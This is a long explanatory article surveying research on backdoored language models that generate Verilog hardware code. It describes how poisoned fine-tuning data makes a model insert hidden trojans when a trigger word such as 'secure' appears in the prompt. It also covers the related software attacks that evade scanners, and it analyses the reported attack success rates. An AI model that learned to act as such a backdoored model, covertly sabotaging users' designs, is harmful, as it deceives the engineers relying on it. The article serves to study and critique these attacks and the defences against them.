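# Backdoored language models for hardware code: how poisoned training makes them write trojans on a trigger

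## How language models write hardware code, and how one can be poisoned

A backdoored hardware-design model is a language model that writes ordinary circuit code for most requests but adds hidden malicious logic when a request contains a particular word or phrase. An attacker introduces this behaviour during training, usually by planting examples in the training data. The attack combines two older problems, hardware trojans (deliberate malicious changes to a circuit) and backdoors in neural networks. *RTL-Breaker* (Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) first demonstrated it for hardware code, and few papers have followed.

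### From a specification to a chip

Chip design starts from a specification, which states in ordinary language what the circuit should do. Engineers turn the specification into code at the register-transfer level (RTL). This code describes the chip's registers, which hold values from one clock tick to the next, and the logic that computes each register's next value. Most RTL code is written in Verilog.

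Software does much of the remaining design work. In the usual flow, as described in *LLMs and the Future of Chip Design* (Wang, Alrahis and colleagues, 2024), a logic-synthesis tool translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections in a specific manufacturing technology. A physical-synthesis tool then turns the netlist into a layout, the geometry a factory prints on silicon. Many design companies own no factory and send the layout to an outside foundry.

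*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the RTL step. The specification, which a few lines of Verilog can meet, describes a circuit with a clock, a reset, a 32-bit input and a 32-bit output. Whenever an input bit falls from 1 to 0 between one clock cycle and the next, the matching output bit must go to 1 and stay there until the next reset.

Engineers simulate such code before they synthesise it. They write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the simulated design and compares its outputs with the expected ones. For the circuit above, a testbench would apply a series of bit patterns and check which output bits had changed. It could not apply every possible series, because a 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion values and the correct output also depends on earlier inputs. Tests of any sizeable design therefore cover only a sample of its behaviour,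 and they can miss logic that reacts only to one unusual value.

Mistakes that reach a finished chip are hard to fix because its logic is built into the silicon, whereas a software company can send its users a corrected program. Wang and colleagues note that engineers usually cannot patch a hardware vulnerability discovered after fabrication. Yang and colleagues write that manufacturing a corrected chip often costs millions of dollars, and that devices already in the field are sometimes impossible to repair. Mell and Bojanova (2024), in *Hardware Security Failure Scenarios*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), say more mildly that hard-coded bugs make resolution and mitigation "challenging". Their wording is fairer as a general rule, because firmware can sometimes work around a flaw and some RTL ends up on reprogrammable chips, whose owners can load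 a new design. Firmware workarounds and new designs don't help much, though, if nobody knows about the flaw.

### Language models that write RTL

*A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (Tabassum, 2026) defines automated RTL generation as the use of language models to translate specifications or functional requirements into synthesizable Verilog, which a synthesis tool can turn into gates. Tabassum attributes the difficulty to the gap between the specification, which is informal and often incomplete, and the code, which must define exactly what happens in each clock cycle. In a typical benchmark task, the model also receives a module header that sets the names and widths of the inputs and outputs, and it fills in the body.

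Early systems wrote code in a single attempt, often with syntax errors. Later systems feed compiler messages and simulation results back to the model so that it can revise its code (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026, *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*). Agents now attempt the whole path from specification to layout. In September 2026 the design-software company Synopsys presented a platform of seven specialised agents for autonomous chip development (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). Full designs remain hard, however. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on complete specification-to-layout tasks and found that 25.0% of their final digital designs met the requirements. On a separate chip-design benchmark from Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents, the best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored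 16.6% (The Information, *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*).

The poisoning experiments use more modest systems than these agents. They are open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters, that researchers have specialised for RTL. A design house may prefer such a model because it can run the model on its own machines and keep its designs private.

The specialising step is fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller and narrower dataset. For an RTL model each training example is a pair: a specification, and the code that answers it. The RTLCoder dataset, for instance, holds about 27,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues ran its code through simulation and kept the 12,000 or so pairs that passed. Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026), in *RTLGuard*, write the quantity that fine-tuning minimises as

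loss = − Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a specification, yᵢ is the code paired with it, and P is the probability that the model assigns to that code given that specification. Training nudges the model's weights until the paired code becomes more probable. Nothing in the formula separates sound code from malicious code. If the dataset pairs a certain kind of request with a sabotaged circuit, a model that reproduces the sabotage gets a lower loss than one that does not.

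Adjusting billions of weights takes a great deal of memory, so most of these studies use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The original weights stay frozen, and training changes only some small matrices added beside them. Where the original model multiplies by a weight matrix W, the adapted model multiplies by

W + (α/r) · B · A

in which B and A are thin matrices, r (the rank) is their narrow dimension, and α is a scaling constant. Rezakhani and colleagues set r to 16 and α to 32. For a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B and A together then hold 131,072 numbers, against 16.8 million in W itself, or less than one percent. The set of added matrices is a LoRA adapter. Its owner can save it as a separate file and share it, and anyone who has the same base model can load it.

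### Measuring whether the code works

The usual measure of an RTL model's competence is pass@k, the expected share of benchmark problems for which at least one of k generated designs passes the functional tests. A common benchmark is VerilogEval, whose second version contains 156 Verilog tasks with testbenches. The evaluator generates n designs for each problem, counts the number c that pass, and computes

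pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k designs drawn at random from the n all fail, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one works.

Suppose a model writes 10 designs for one problem and 4 pass, so n = 10 and c = 4. For k = 1, the problem scores 1 − C(6, 1)/C(10, 1) = 1 − 6/10 = 0.4, which is the fraction that passed. For k = 5, it scores 1 − 6/252, or about 0.98, because five designs drawn from the ten will almost always include one that passes. The model's pass@k is the average of these scores over all problems. Mankali and colleagues use n = 10 and k = 1. Rezakhani and colleagues instead take one deterministic answer per problem, so their pass@1 is the share of problems solved.

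A high pass@1 means that designs did what the testbenches checked. It carries no information about logic that the testbenches never exercised.

### The trigger phrase and the activation condition

A typical hardware trojan lies dormant until a signal value or event inside the finished circuit, called the activation condition, sets it off. The payload is the malicious logic. Mankali and colleagues use "payload" for the entire malicious modification, whereas trojan specialists often use it only for the part that does the damage. Rezakhani and colleagues sort trojans by effect into those that change what the circuit does, leak information, deny service or degrade performance.

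Hardware security has traditionally focused on trojans inserted by an untrusted foundry or an outside design firm. A backdoored RTL model adds another route, because the designer's own assistant writes the trojan into the source code. The trigger phrase is the wording in the prompt that makes the model write this malicious code. It is separate from the activation condition, which sets off the trojan in the finished hardware. Machine learning and hardware security both use the word "trigger" for their own cue, so Mankali and colleagues distinguish the two in a footnote.

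In the opening example from Mankali and colleagues, the trigger phrase is the word "secure". The poisoned model writes a normal memory module unless the prompt asks for a secure one, in which case it makes a small addition to the logic that reads out data. The memory takes an 8-bit address, so it has 256 locations. It returns the stored data at every address except the highest, where it returns a fixed value instead. They report that their fine-tuned model reproduced this addition systematically.

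| | Trigger phrase | Activation condition |
|---|---|---|
| Where it occurs | In the prompt to the model | In the signals of the finished circuit |
| When it matters | While the model writes the code | While the circuit runs |
| In the memory example | The word "secure" | A read from the highest address |
| What follows | The model adds the payload | The memory returns a wrong value |

The attack is hidden in both the model and the code it writes. Someone who evaluates the model with ordinary prompts will see clean memories, because those prompts don't contain the trigger word. A simulation of the sabotaged memory will also show correct data unless it reads the top address. The trojan in this example is poorly hidden, since a testbench could easily read all 256 locations of so small a memory. Mankali and colleagues treat stealthy payloads as a secondary goal and point out that an attacker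 could borrow better-hidden trojans from existing research. Some payloads have no activation condition, such as another of their examples, an adder that always computes correct sums but uses a slower design than it should.

The victim types the trigger phrase, which departs from the standard description of a backdoor attack. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) describes backdoor poisoning of predictive systems, such as image classifiers, as requiring control over both the training data and the deployed model's inputs, because the attacker has to place the cue in the input. Someone attacking an RTL model can do so without controlling the inputs by choosing a word that designers will use anyway, but then has less control over when the backdoor fires. A word that is too rare may never appear in a real request, and one that is too common will produce trojans in so many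 designs that somebody is likely to notice.

### The attacker's aim, stated formally

Yang and colleagues write the aim as a function with two cases. Let M be the poisoned model, x the specification, h the module header and t the trigger phrase. Then

M(x, h) = a benign design, if x does not contain t

M(x, h) = a malicious design, if x contains t

The attack leaves the module header unchanged because altered inputs and outputs would break the testbench and expose the change at once.

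Real models only approximate this, because they generate code probabilistically. Mankali and colleagues therefore describe the goal as making specific malicious code more likely if and only if the trigger phrase is present. "Benign" also has to be read loosely. Yang and colleagues define it as functionally correct, but the three unpoisoned models they tested solved only 35% to 42% of the VerilogEval problems. An attacker can realistically hope for a model that does about as well as an unpoisoned one when the phrase is absent.

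Pass@1 on ordinary prompts serves to check the first case. For the second, researchers report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of prompts containing the trigger phrase for which they judge the output to contain the payload:

ASR = (number of outputs judged to contain the payload) / (number of prompts containing the trigger phrase)

If 100 such prompts yield 90 designs with the payload, the ASR is 90%. Studies differ in how they judge whether a design contains the payload. Yang and colleagues search the generated code for the specific trojan pattern they trained into the model. Rezakhani and colleagues, whose trojans vary, use another language model to label each design as clean or trojaned. Two studies can therefore report the same ASR but have measured different things. ASR also does not count trojans that appear without the trigger phrase, or measure how likely the activation condition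 is to occur in a working chip.

### Who does the poisoning

NIST distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters. These two attackers are quite different, and either could poison an RTL model.

A data-only attacker puts poisoned pairs where developers will collect them but does not control the training. Mankali and colleagues assume this attacker, who might own a GitHub repository or tamper with a company's internal dataset. *SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) specifies that the attacker cannot influence the model's architecture, the optimisation procedure, the hyperparameters, the loss function or the tools that later verify the design. Yang and colleagues assume the same and add that the attacker has no control over deployment. The poisoned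 examples also have to survive any data cleaning the developer does. Mankali and colleagues discarded code with invalid syntax from their base dataset, and Yang and colleagues' simulation filter removed more than half of theirs. The developer may be honest and may pass the finished model on to others without knowing that it contains a backdoor.

A malicious supplier controls everything that goes into the finished weights or adapter it hands over. It can poison as much of the dataset as it likes, retrain until the backdoor works, and run the public benchmarks before release to check that nothing looks odd. Rezakhani and colleagues allow for this case in *RTLGuard*, where they mention adversaries that include "even model providers" and third-party models whose training history the user cannot check. But they describe the attack itself as an adversary slipping malicious samples into a fine-tuning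 corpus, so the paper does not settle on one assumption about how much of the training the attacker controls.

The poisoning rate is the share of fine-tuning examples that the attacker has supplied or altered. Mankali and colleagues used 4% to 5%, and Yang and colleagues call 1% to 5% typical. In *RTLGuard* the rate was 80%, with trojans in 8,000 of the 10,000 fine-tuning examples. A supplier who assembles the whole dataset could reach that rate, but someone who contributes a few files to a public repository could not. A developer who looked at the data at all would probably notice that something was wrong.

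An adapter alone can hold the backdoor. *SafeTune*, *RTLGuard* and *Semantic Consensus Decoding* poisoned their models by LoRA fine-tuning with the base weights frozen, so whatever the models learned about the trigger phrase was stored in the added matrices. A malicious supplier could therefore leave a well-known base model unchanged and distribute only a small adapter file.

The choice of attacker also limits what an experiment can establish. If an attack succeeds with a few percent of planted data, a malicious supplier could use it too, because a supplier can always plant the same data. But a backdoor that took hold at a poisoning rate of 80% is weak evidence about what an attacker who can only plant data could achieve.

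## From poisoned software models to the first hardware demonstration

The method for attacking RTL models comes mostly from research on models that write ordinary software, and *RTL-Breaker* builds directly on that research. The software researchers also measured several things that the first hardware study left out, so their results help in judging that study.

### Poisoning code completion

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked code completion, the editor feature that suggests how to finish a line of code. They trained two completion systems on Python code from 2,800 popular GitHub repositories. One used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the other followed Pythia, a design Microsoft had used in one of its products. They then trained both systems again with at least 800 extra files for each kind of insecure choice they wanted to teach. Some of these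 files selected ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns in data because it encrypts identical blocks identically.

Poisoning raised the share of cases in which GPT-2 suggested ECB encryption first from 0% to 100%. For an obsolete version of a web-security protocol, the share rose from 2.2% to 90.5%. Other suggestions hardly changed, with the right answer among the top five in 92.6% to 92.9% of cases, compared with 92.7% before. But the encryption attack mostly failed on Pythia, which almost never suggested ECB first.

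This backdoor needed no trigger phrase and fired wherever a programmer had to choose an encryption mode. In a second version, Schuster and colleagues linked the bad suggestion to text that identifies one project, such as a copyright line, which is close to a trigger phrase. The targeting was much more precise when the attacker controlled training. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 directly on their poisoned files, ECB was the top suggestion in 73.6% of the target project's files and 0.3% of other files. When they could only add files to the training data, the figures were 49.5% and 22.0%, so the backdoor often fired in projects the attacker had not chosen.

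The poisoned files also contained the insecure code in plain sight, so a developer could find it with static analysis, which scans code for known bad patterns without running it. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) looked for ways around such scans. They first moved the poisoned code into docstrings, blocks of descriptive text that scanners usually skip. They then left one suspicious word of the insecure code out of the training data, and the model learned to copy the missing word from another line of the programmer's file.

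They tested these attacks on a model with 350 million parameters, using 160 poisoned files among 80,000, or 0.2%. They measured the share of prompts for which at least one of ten suggestions contained the insecure code, which gives higher rates than an ASR based on single outputs. Averaged over four vulnerabilities, the plain attack scored 41.9%, the docstring version 41.3% and the missing-word version 20.4%. Moving the poison into docstrings barely lowered the success rate, while withholding a word roughly halved it. The attacks did worst with insecure code that was rare to begin with, and the hardest payload appeared only seven times in 18,310 repositories.

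A developer could still scan the code that the poisoned model wrote. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, evaded such scans by having GPT-4 rewrite the insecure code until scanners no longer flagged it, while keeping its effect. In one case study, after one pass through the training data, they collected 400 suggestions for prompts with the trigger phrase. Scanners flagged all 154 insecure suggestions from the older attack but none of the 178 from the attack with the rewritten code.

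### Why hardware code is different

Mankali and colleagues argue that detection methods for software backdoors don't carry over to hardware code, because they look for software keywords and for specific flaws such as buffer overflows. The argument is convincing for scanners. A scanner can find an insecure function call by searching for its name, but the payload in a sabotaged circuit may be only a comparison between a signal and a constant, which is common in legitimate circuits. Reviewers can tell whether a particular comparison belongs there only by checking the specification.

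Someone attacking hardware code has less to fear from scanners than someone attacking software, but more to fear from functional testing in simulation. A program that uses a weak encryption mode still encrypts and decrypts correctly, so it passes its tests. Most of the payloads in *RTL-Breaker*, however, produce wrong outputs, and any test that happens to supply the right input will expose them. Hardware teams also routinely compare a design with a reference model of its intended behaviour, as Mankali and colleagues acknowledge.

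A completion system responds to the code around the cursor, whereas an RTL model responds to a plain-language description, so an attacker can choose ordinary words as triggers. Wu and Sang (2024), in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger*, had tried something similar in software three months before *RTL-Breaker* appeared. Their trigger was a statement that the user cannot write code, so the model would give malicious programs to the people least able to spot them.

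### How RTL-Breaker poisons a model

Mankali and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B, an open general-purpose model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on Verilog that an earlier project, VeriGen, had gathered from GitHub and textbooks, after removing comments they judged irrelevant. They ran the experiments on a server with a 32-gigabyte Nvidia V100 graphics card, so the attack does not need much computing power.

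To choose triggers, the researchers counted how often words and code patterns occur in the training corpus and looked for rare ones. They wanted triggers that would not fire by accident and that a defender would not find by analyzing word frequencies. "Robust" and "secure" were promising candidates. The researchers note that these words suit an attacker who wants to undermine the designs that are supposed to be robust and secure.

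The counts are an imperfect guide, though, because they come from Verilog files, while the trigger phrase has to occur in a designer's request. A word that is rare in code can be common in requests.

A handful of poisoned examples might have no effect among so many clean ones, so Mankali and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the prompts and produce varied versions of both the malicious and the clean code. They intended this variety to help the model recognise the trigger and maintain its performance on ordinary requests. Schuster and colleagues had used a similar contrast in their project-specific attack, pairing bad examples that contained the identifying text with good examples that did not.

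These clean variants make the reported poisoning rate of 4% to 5% harder to interpret. For a memory module, the researchers describe using 95 clean samples and 4 or 5 poisoned ones. If the rate applies separately to each type of circuit, the poisoned share of the whole dataset could be much smaller. But an attacker who also has to plant the clean variants supplies far more than 5% of the examples for that type of circuit. The researchers don't give a total number of samples that would resolve this.

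### The five case studies

Mankali and colleagues tried putting the trigger in five places. It is always in the user's prompt, but it has a different role in the design each time.

| Where the trigger sits | Cue | Circuit | Effect of the payload | Inputs that give a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | "arithmetic" | 4-bit adder | Slower design | None |
| Code comment | "simple" and "secure" | Priority encoder | Wrong input number | 1 of 16 |
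| Module name | "robust" | Round-robin arbiter | Unfair access | 1 of 16 |
| Signal name | "writefifo" | FIFO buffer | Lost data | 1 of 256 |
| Code construct | "negedge" | Memory | Wrong data | 1 of 256 |

The trigger can be a word in the prompt. If the user asks for an "arithmetic" adder, the poisoned model writes a ripple-carry adder, in which each bit waits for the carry from the bit below. Otherwise it writes a carry look-ahead adder, which uses extra logic to work out the carries in parallel. Both should give the same sums, so no functional test can catch the switch, which is why Mankali and colleagues consider such payloads particularly hard to detect.

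In their printed example, however, the adder labelled as clean mistakenly applies each carry one bit too far to the left. When it adds 1 and 1, the carry from the lowest bit should go into the second bit and give binary 0010, or 2. The printed code puts it into the third bit and gives 0100, or 4. The sum is wrong whenever any of the three lower bits produces a carry, which happens for 148 of the 256 possible pairs of inputs. The ripple-carry adder that represents the attack adds 1 and 1 correctly.

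A testbench would therefore reject the clean design and accept the poisoned one. The idea behind the case study still holds, because a correct look-ahead adder is easy to write, but this pair of outputs does not show an attack lowering quality. The two prompts also differ in more than the word "arithmetic", and a ripple-carry adder is a standard textbook answer to either. Attributing the choice to the backdoor would require knowing how often an unpoisoned model writes a ripple-carry adder for the same prompt.

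An attacker can put the trigger words in a code comment. In one example, the poisoned training sample is a priority encoder, a circuit that reports the number of its highest-priority active input. A comment in the sample contains the words "simple" and "secure", and the code reports input 2 as input 3. When a user later asks for a simple and secure encoder, the model writes both the harmless-looking comment and the fault.

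In the printed training sample, the two cue words appear only in the comment, not in the request. Training on that pair makes the model more likely to write the faulty encoder even when the request has no cue words, so this backdoor may fire without its trigger more easily than the others. The printed encoder also has faults beyond the payload. For example, when inputs 1 and 2 are both active, it outputs the code for input 0.

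One possible defense against this attack is to delete all comments from the training data. Mankali and colleagues tried this and found that pass@1 became 1.62 times worse. If that means pass@1 was divided by 1.62, a model that solved 40% of problems would then solve about 25%. The researchers conclude that developers need tools that remove only malicious comments. They do not report whether deleting comments stopped the backdoor. The faulty encoder would still have been in the dataset as an answer to a plain request.

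A round-robin arbiter lets several users of a shared resource take turns. When a prompt asks for a module name containing "robust", the backdoored model writes a sabotaged arbiter. Whenever requesters 0, 2 and 3 request access at the same time, this arbiter grants it to requester 2, regardless of whose turn it is. Requesters 0 and 3 get no access for as long as that pattern lasts.

A signal name can be the trigger. A FIFO buffer returns data in the order it arrived. If the user asks for one with a write-enable signal called "writefifo", the backdoored model adds logic that skips the write for one particular byte value but still moves on to the next slot. A later read of that slot returns whatever it held before.

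For an attacker, names have an advantage over "secure" because they can be specific to one organisation. An attacker who knew a company's naming conventions could target that company, much as Schuster and colleagues targeted single projects.

**Code construct.** The trigger here is "negedge", the Verilog keyword for the falling edge of a signal. When a prompt asks for a memory that operates on the clock's falling edge, the model adds the fixed-value payload from the "secure" memory example. The constant in the printed code differs from the one in the accompanying text. The code also uses two undeclared signal names, so a standard Verilog compiler should reject it.

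### How far the results go

The reported measurements of the poisoned models are their pass@1 scores relative to the clean model, 0.97 for the module-name backdoor and 0.95 for the signal-name backdoor. If the clean model solved 40% of VerilogEval's 156 problems, a ratio of 0.95 would mean about three fewer solved. Mankali and colleagues give no absolute scores or repeated runs, so chance could account for differences of this size. The ratios suggest that poisoning left the models' ordinary ability largely intact, but they provide little evidence about the payload because the benchmark was not written to include the triggers.

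The paper does not report a systematic ASR. Each case study involved ten designs, of which it discusses one, and its claim of reliability is based on a statement that the memory payload appeared consistently. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a wide range of success rates. A backdoor that fires 75% of the time would produce that result in about 6% of such experiments. Later work by Yang and colleagues supports the main claim. They measured an ASR of 82% to 94% on VerilogEval for a trigger of the same type.

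The other missing number is how often the payload appears when the trigger phrase is absent. Wu and Sang call this the exposure rate:

exposure rate = (number of outputs containing the payload) / (number of prompts), for prompts without the trigger phrase

A high ASR would support the "if" in the attacker's "if and only if" goal, but the "only if" needs a low exposure rate.

The software results give reason to expect differences between the five triggers. Yan and colleagues collected 400 suggestions for prompts without the trigger. When the model had been trained with an English comment as the trigger, at most 2 suggestions contained their disguised payloads. When the trigger was an unrelated line of code, 55 to 80 did after one pass through the training data and 9 to 15 after three. When it was a common import statement, about 30 did at first, falling to between 10 and 12. Yan and colleagues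 suggest that code triggers look too much like normal programming for the model to reliably tell them apart. The problem was much smaller for another vulnerability they tested.

"Negedge" is a trigger of this riskier kind. It is a basic part of Verilog, and engineers routinely use it for circuits that reset when a signal goes low, so it fits poorly with the researchers' requirement that triggers be rare in typical hardware code. Linking it to memory designs reduces the risk, because a request for an adder with such a reset should not set off the backdoor. But a designer who needs a falling-edge memory has no reason to avoid the word, and *RTL-Breaker* does not test how reliably the backdoor requires both the word and a memory design.

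"Negedge" is also unusual because it changes what the circuit should do. Yang and colleagues argue that attackers will favour words with no effect on function, such as "secure", and cite *RTL-Breaker* as an example. That description fits the "secure" trigger but not "negedge".

The payloads are simple, as the table's last column shows. A testbench that wrote 1,000 random bytes to the sabotaged FIFO would include the fatal value about 98% of the time. A careful reader would not need a testbench, because comments in the printed output describe the FIFO payload's behaviour as faulty and the arbiter payload as forcing the grant regardless of priority.

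Mankali and colleagues, who treat stealthy payloads as a secondary goal, call it "arguably trivial" to reuse known trojans that are better hidden. That may well be true of copying a trojan into a training file, but getting the model to reproduce it correctly in new designs may be harder. In the case study by Yan and colleagues, the share of malicious suggestions that worked fell from 97% with a lightly disguised payload to 85% with a heavily disguised one, partly because the longer code ran into a length limit. A trojan that waits for a rare sequence of events needs more logic than a single comparison, and the model has to connect that logic properly to whatever circuit the user requested. The five case studies did not test whether a model can do this.

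## Controlled measurements of how reliably the trigger works

*RTL-Breaker* did not establish how often a trigger phrase produces the payload. Three papers from 2026 report figures, mostly around 90%. All three propose defences, and the attack success rates (ASRs) below come from the unprotected models built for comparison. The experiments behind these rates are very different, and only Yang and colleagues provide good evidence that the trigger phrase itself makes the model write the trojan.

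| | Yang and colleagues | *SafeTune* | *RTLGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | CodeLlama-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, CodeLlama-13B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 14B, CodeV-R1, CodeLlama-13B |
| Fine-tuning examples | About 12,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Poisoning rate | 5% | Not stated | 80% |
| Trigger phrase | A rare token, a sentence or the word "security" | Varied wording | Not specified |
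| Payload | The same two lines each time | Variants of 70 trojans | Varied trojans of four kinds |
| Judge | Search for a fixed pattern | Not stated | Another language model |
| Test prompts | 156 and 56 | 125 | 100 |
| ASR | 82% to 100% | 94%, 96% | 91%, 94%, 68%, 93% |

CodeV-R1 is a model that its developers had already specialised for Verilog. The others are general code models.

### Three triggers and one fixed payload

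Yang and colleagues altered about 600 of their training pairs (5%), adding a trigger phrase to each specification and the same two lines to the code. The lines copy the module's input into an extra register that the rest of the circuit never uses, so the circuit's outputs stay correct. The payload has no activation condition. The researchers argue that an attacker could later recover the copied data through a side channel, meaning a physical trace such as the chip's power consumption.

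They compared three triggers. The crudest is the token "cf", which means nothing in a specification, inserted three times. Another is the sentence "Make sure the code is correct." The most natural one, adapted from *RTL-Breaker*, asks for a "security Verilog module" instead of a "Verilog module". They inserted the triggers into all 156 VerilogEval tasks, with these results:

| Trigger | CodeLlama-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Average |
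|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf", three times | 88.5% | 87.8% | 94.2% | 90.2% |
| Sentence | 89.1% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 89.1% |
| "security" | 89.1% | 82.1% | 93.6% | 88.2% |

An attacker who chooses the natural word over the meaningless token therefore succeeds about two percentage points less often. That difference may be due to chance, since a rate near 90% measured on 156 prompts has a margin of error of about five points. On ResBench, a set of 56 more complex and realistic designs, the average was 93%.

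On benchmark tasks, the trigger made the models add the payload to circuits that the researchers had not poisoned, so the models did more than replay their training examples. But this payload is very easy to transfer, because it is nearly the same text every time and the model only has to fill in the name of an input. The experiment does not show that a model could fit a more complicated trojan, with its own activation condition, into a new circuit.

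Yang and colleagues don't report an exposure rate, the share of ordinary prompts that produce the payload anyway. They give pass@1 for the poisoned models on prompts that contain the trigger, where Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored between 44.2% and 47.4%, compared with 41.7% for a cleanly trained version on ordinary prompts. These scores confirm that the payload does not break functional tests, but they don't show what the poisoned model writes without the trigger.

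The best evidence on that point is a by-product of their defence, which makes the model rely on a copy of the specification without the trigger. At the strongest setting, each model's average ASR was between 0% and 1.2%, whereas the same weights produced the trojan nine times out of ten without the defence.

### Poisoning rate and model size

The attack success rate depends heavily on the amount of poisoned data. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over the three triggers, Yang and colleagues measured 45.5% at a poisoning rate of 1% (about 120 of roughly 12,000 training pairs), 92.1% at 5% (about 600) and 97.0% at 10% (about 1,200). The first 600 examples therefore account for most of the effect, and doubling that number adds only about five points.

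At a poisoning rate of 1%, the low end of what the researchers call typical, the backdoor activates a little less than half the time. That might be enough for an attacker who needs only one compromised chip, but one who wants the trojan in every "security" module from a particular company would need a higher rate.

*RTL-Breaker* described using only 4 or 5 poisoned samples for a type of circuit, but its test was easier because the prompts asked for the same type of circuit that the samples contained.

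Larger models were more vulnerable, with the average ASR rising from 78.6% to 94.2% across Qwen2.5-Coder models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' greater capacity to memorise the backdoor. Alternatively, small models may produce the payload with mistakes, which a search for a fixed pattern would count as failures. In either case, choosing a bigger model would not protect a design house. Model size also mattered much less than the amount of poison. A model 28 times larger had an ASR about 16 points higher, while using five times as many poisoned examples raised it by 47 points.

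### When most of the training data contains trojans

Rezakhani and colleagues, in *RTLGuard*, used far more poisoned data. They took 5,000 clean pairs from OriGen, an existing RTL dataset, and had a 120-billion-parameter open model insert trojans into the code. They told it to preserve each circuit's normal function and make the malicious behaviour activate only under a rare condition. The training set contained 8,000 of these trojaned samples, split equally among the four kinds of trojan, and 2,000 clean ones.

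| Model | ASR | Pass@1 before poisoning | Pass@1 after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 91% | 32.1% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 94% | 41.7% | 17.9% |
| CodeV-R1 | 68% | 57.1% | 29.5% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 93% | 35.9% | 21.2% |

The attack success rates come from 100 held-out OriGen prompts. The paper reports the same four rates for 100 prompts from another dataset, RTL++. Four exact matches would be very unlikely by chance, so the second set adds little independent support.

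Anyone who ran the VerilogEval benchmark would notice this attack. It cut the number of problems Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved from 50 to 30 out of 156, and the 14-billion-parameter version lost more than half of its score. The loss is even larger relative to a cleanly fine-tuned model, which is the fairer comparison because people fine-tune a model on RTL code to improve it. Yang and colleagues' clean fine-tuning brought Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to 65 solved problems. A customer would have no reason to adopt a supposedly specialised model that does worse than the free one it came from. In *RTL-Breaker*, by contrast, poisoning hardly lowered the models' scores.

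High ASRs do not require this much damage. In *SafeTune*, Rezakhani and colleagues reported a pass@1 of 37.1% for their poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 32.6% for CodeLlama-13B, with ASRs of 94% and 96%. The very high poisoning rate in *RTLGuard* is a likely reason for the difference, though the two experiments also used different amounts of training data, which may have contributed.

### Whether the trojans depend on the trigger

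A model that put a trojan into every design would have an ASR of 100%, but it would not have a backdoor. Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, a study of models that write Python, define the attacker's objective in a way that rules this out. Applied to hardware, it is to maximise

score = P(payload | trigger phrase present) + P(no payload | trigger phrase absent)

The first term is the ASR, and the second is one minus the exposure rate. A perfect backdoor scores 2. A model that ignores the trigger writes a trojan with the same probability p whether or not the trigger is present, so it always scores p + (1 − p) = 1.

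*RTLGuard* reports only the first term, an ASR of 91%, so the score could be anywhere from 0.91 to 1.91. It may be low, because a model that learned nothing about triggers and wrote trojans as often as it had seen them in training would reach an ASR of 80%. CodeV-R1 was below that, at 68%. The paper mentions semantic triggers in the prompt but never specifies them, and its description of the poisoned data concerns activation conditions inside the circuits. It therefore doesn't establish that the trojans appear only when a trigger phrase is present.

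*SafeTune* doesn't establish this either. The researchers used ChatGPT to expand 70 trojans, taken from the public collection Trust-Hub and recent studies, into 2,500 samples. The trojans are in five designs: two encryption cores (AES and RSA), a microcontroller (PIC), a serial port (UART) and a memory (SRAM). Poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had an ASR of 100% on AES and UART but 80% on PIC. CodeLlama-13B had 100% on every design except SRAM, where it had 76%.

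The clean training samples came from a separate dataset, RTL++. If it contained few clean AES cores, the model could have learned that AES requests call for a trojan, whatever else the prompt contains. The researchers also describe scoring prompts for risk by looking for trojan-related terms and suspicious numeric conditions. If the test prompts contained such wording, even an unpoisoned model might have written trojan-like code, because the user had in effect asked for it.

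Rewording the prompts lowered Qwen's attack success rate on four of the designs, but the rate on PIC stayed at 80%. Rezakhani and colleagues suggest that some payloads are triggered by broader patterns of meaning than exact words. It would also help to know what the poisoned model writes for the same designs without trigger wording, and what an unpoisoned model writes for the original prompts, but the paper reports neither.

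It is also unclear how far these trojans would carry over to new circuits. The training and test samples did not overlap, but both could include variants of the same 70 trojans, so a model could do well on the test by reproducing what was in its training data.

### Deciding what counts as a trojan

Yang and colleagues could search the output for a known pattern because their payload never changes. Anyone can repeat that test, and it will not count an ordinary bug as a trojan. It could miss a payload that the model had rewritten, so the trigger may work slightly more often than reported.

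The trojans in *RTLGuard* vary too much to detect with a text search, so Rezakhani and colleagues used a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, as a judge. They gave it each specification with the generated code, and it labeled the type of any trojan it reported.

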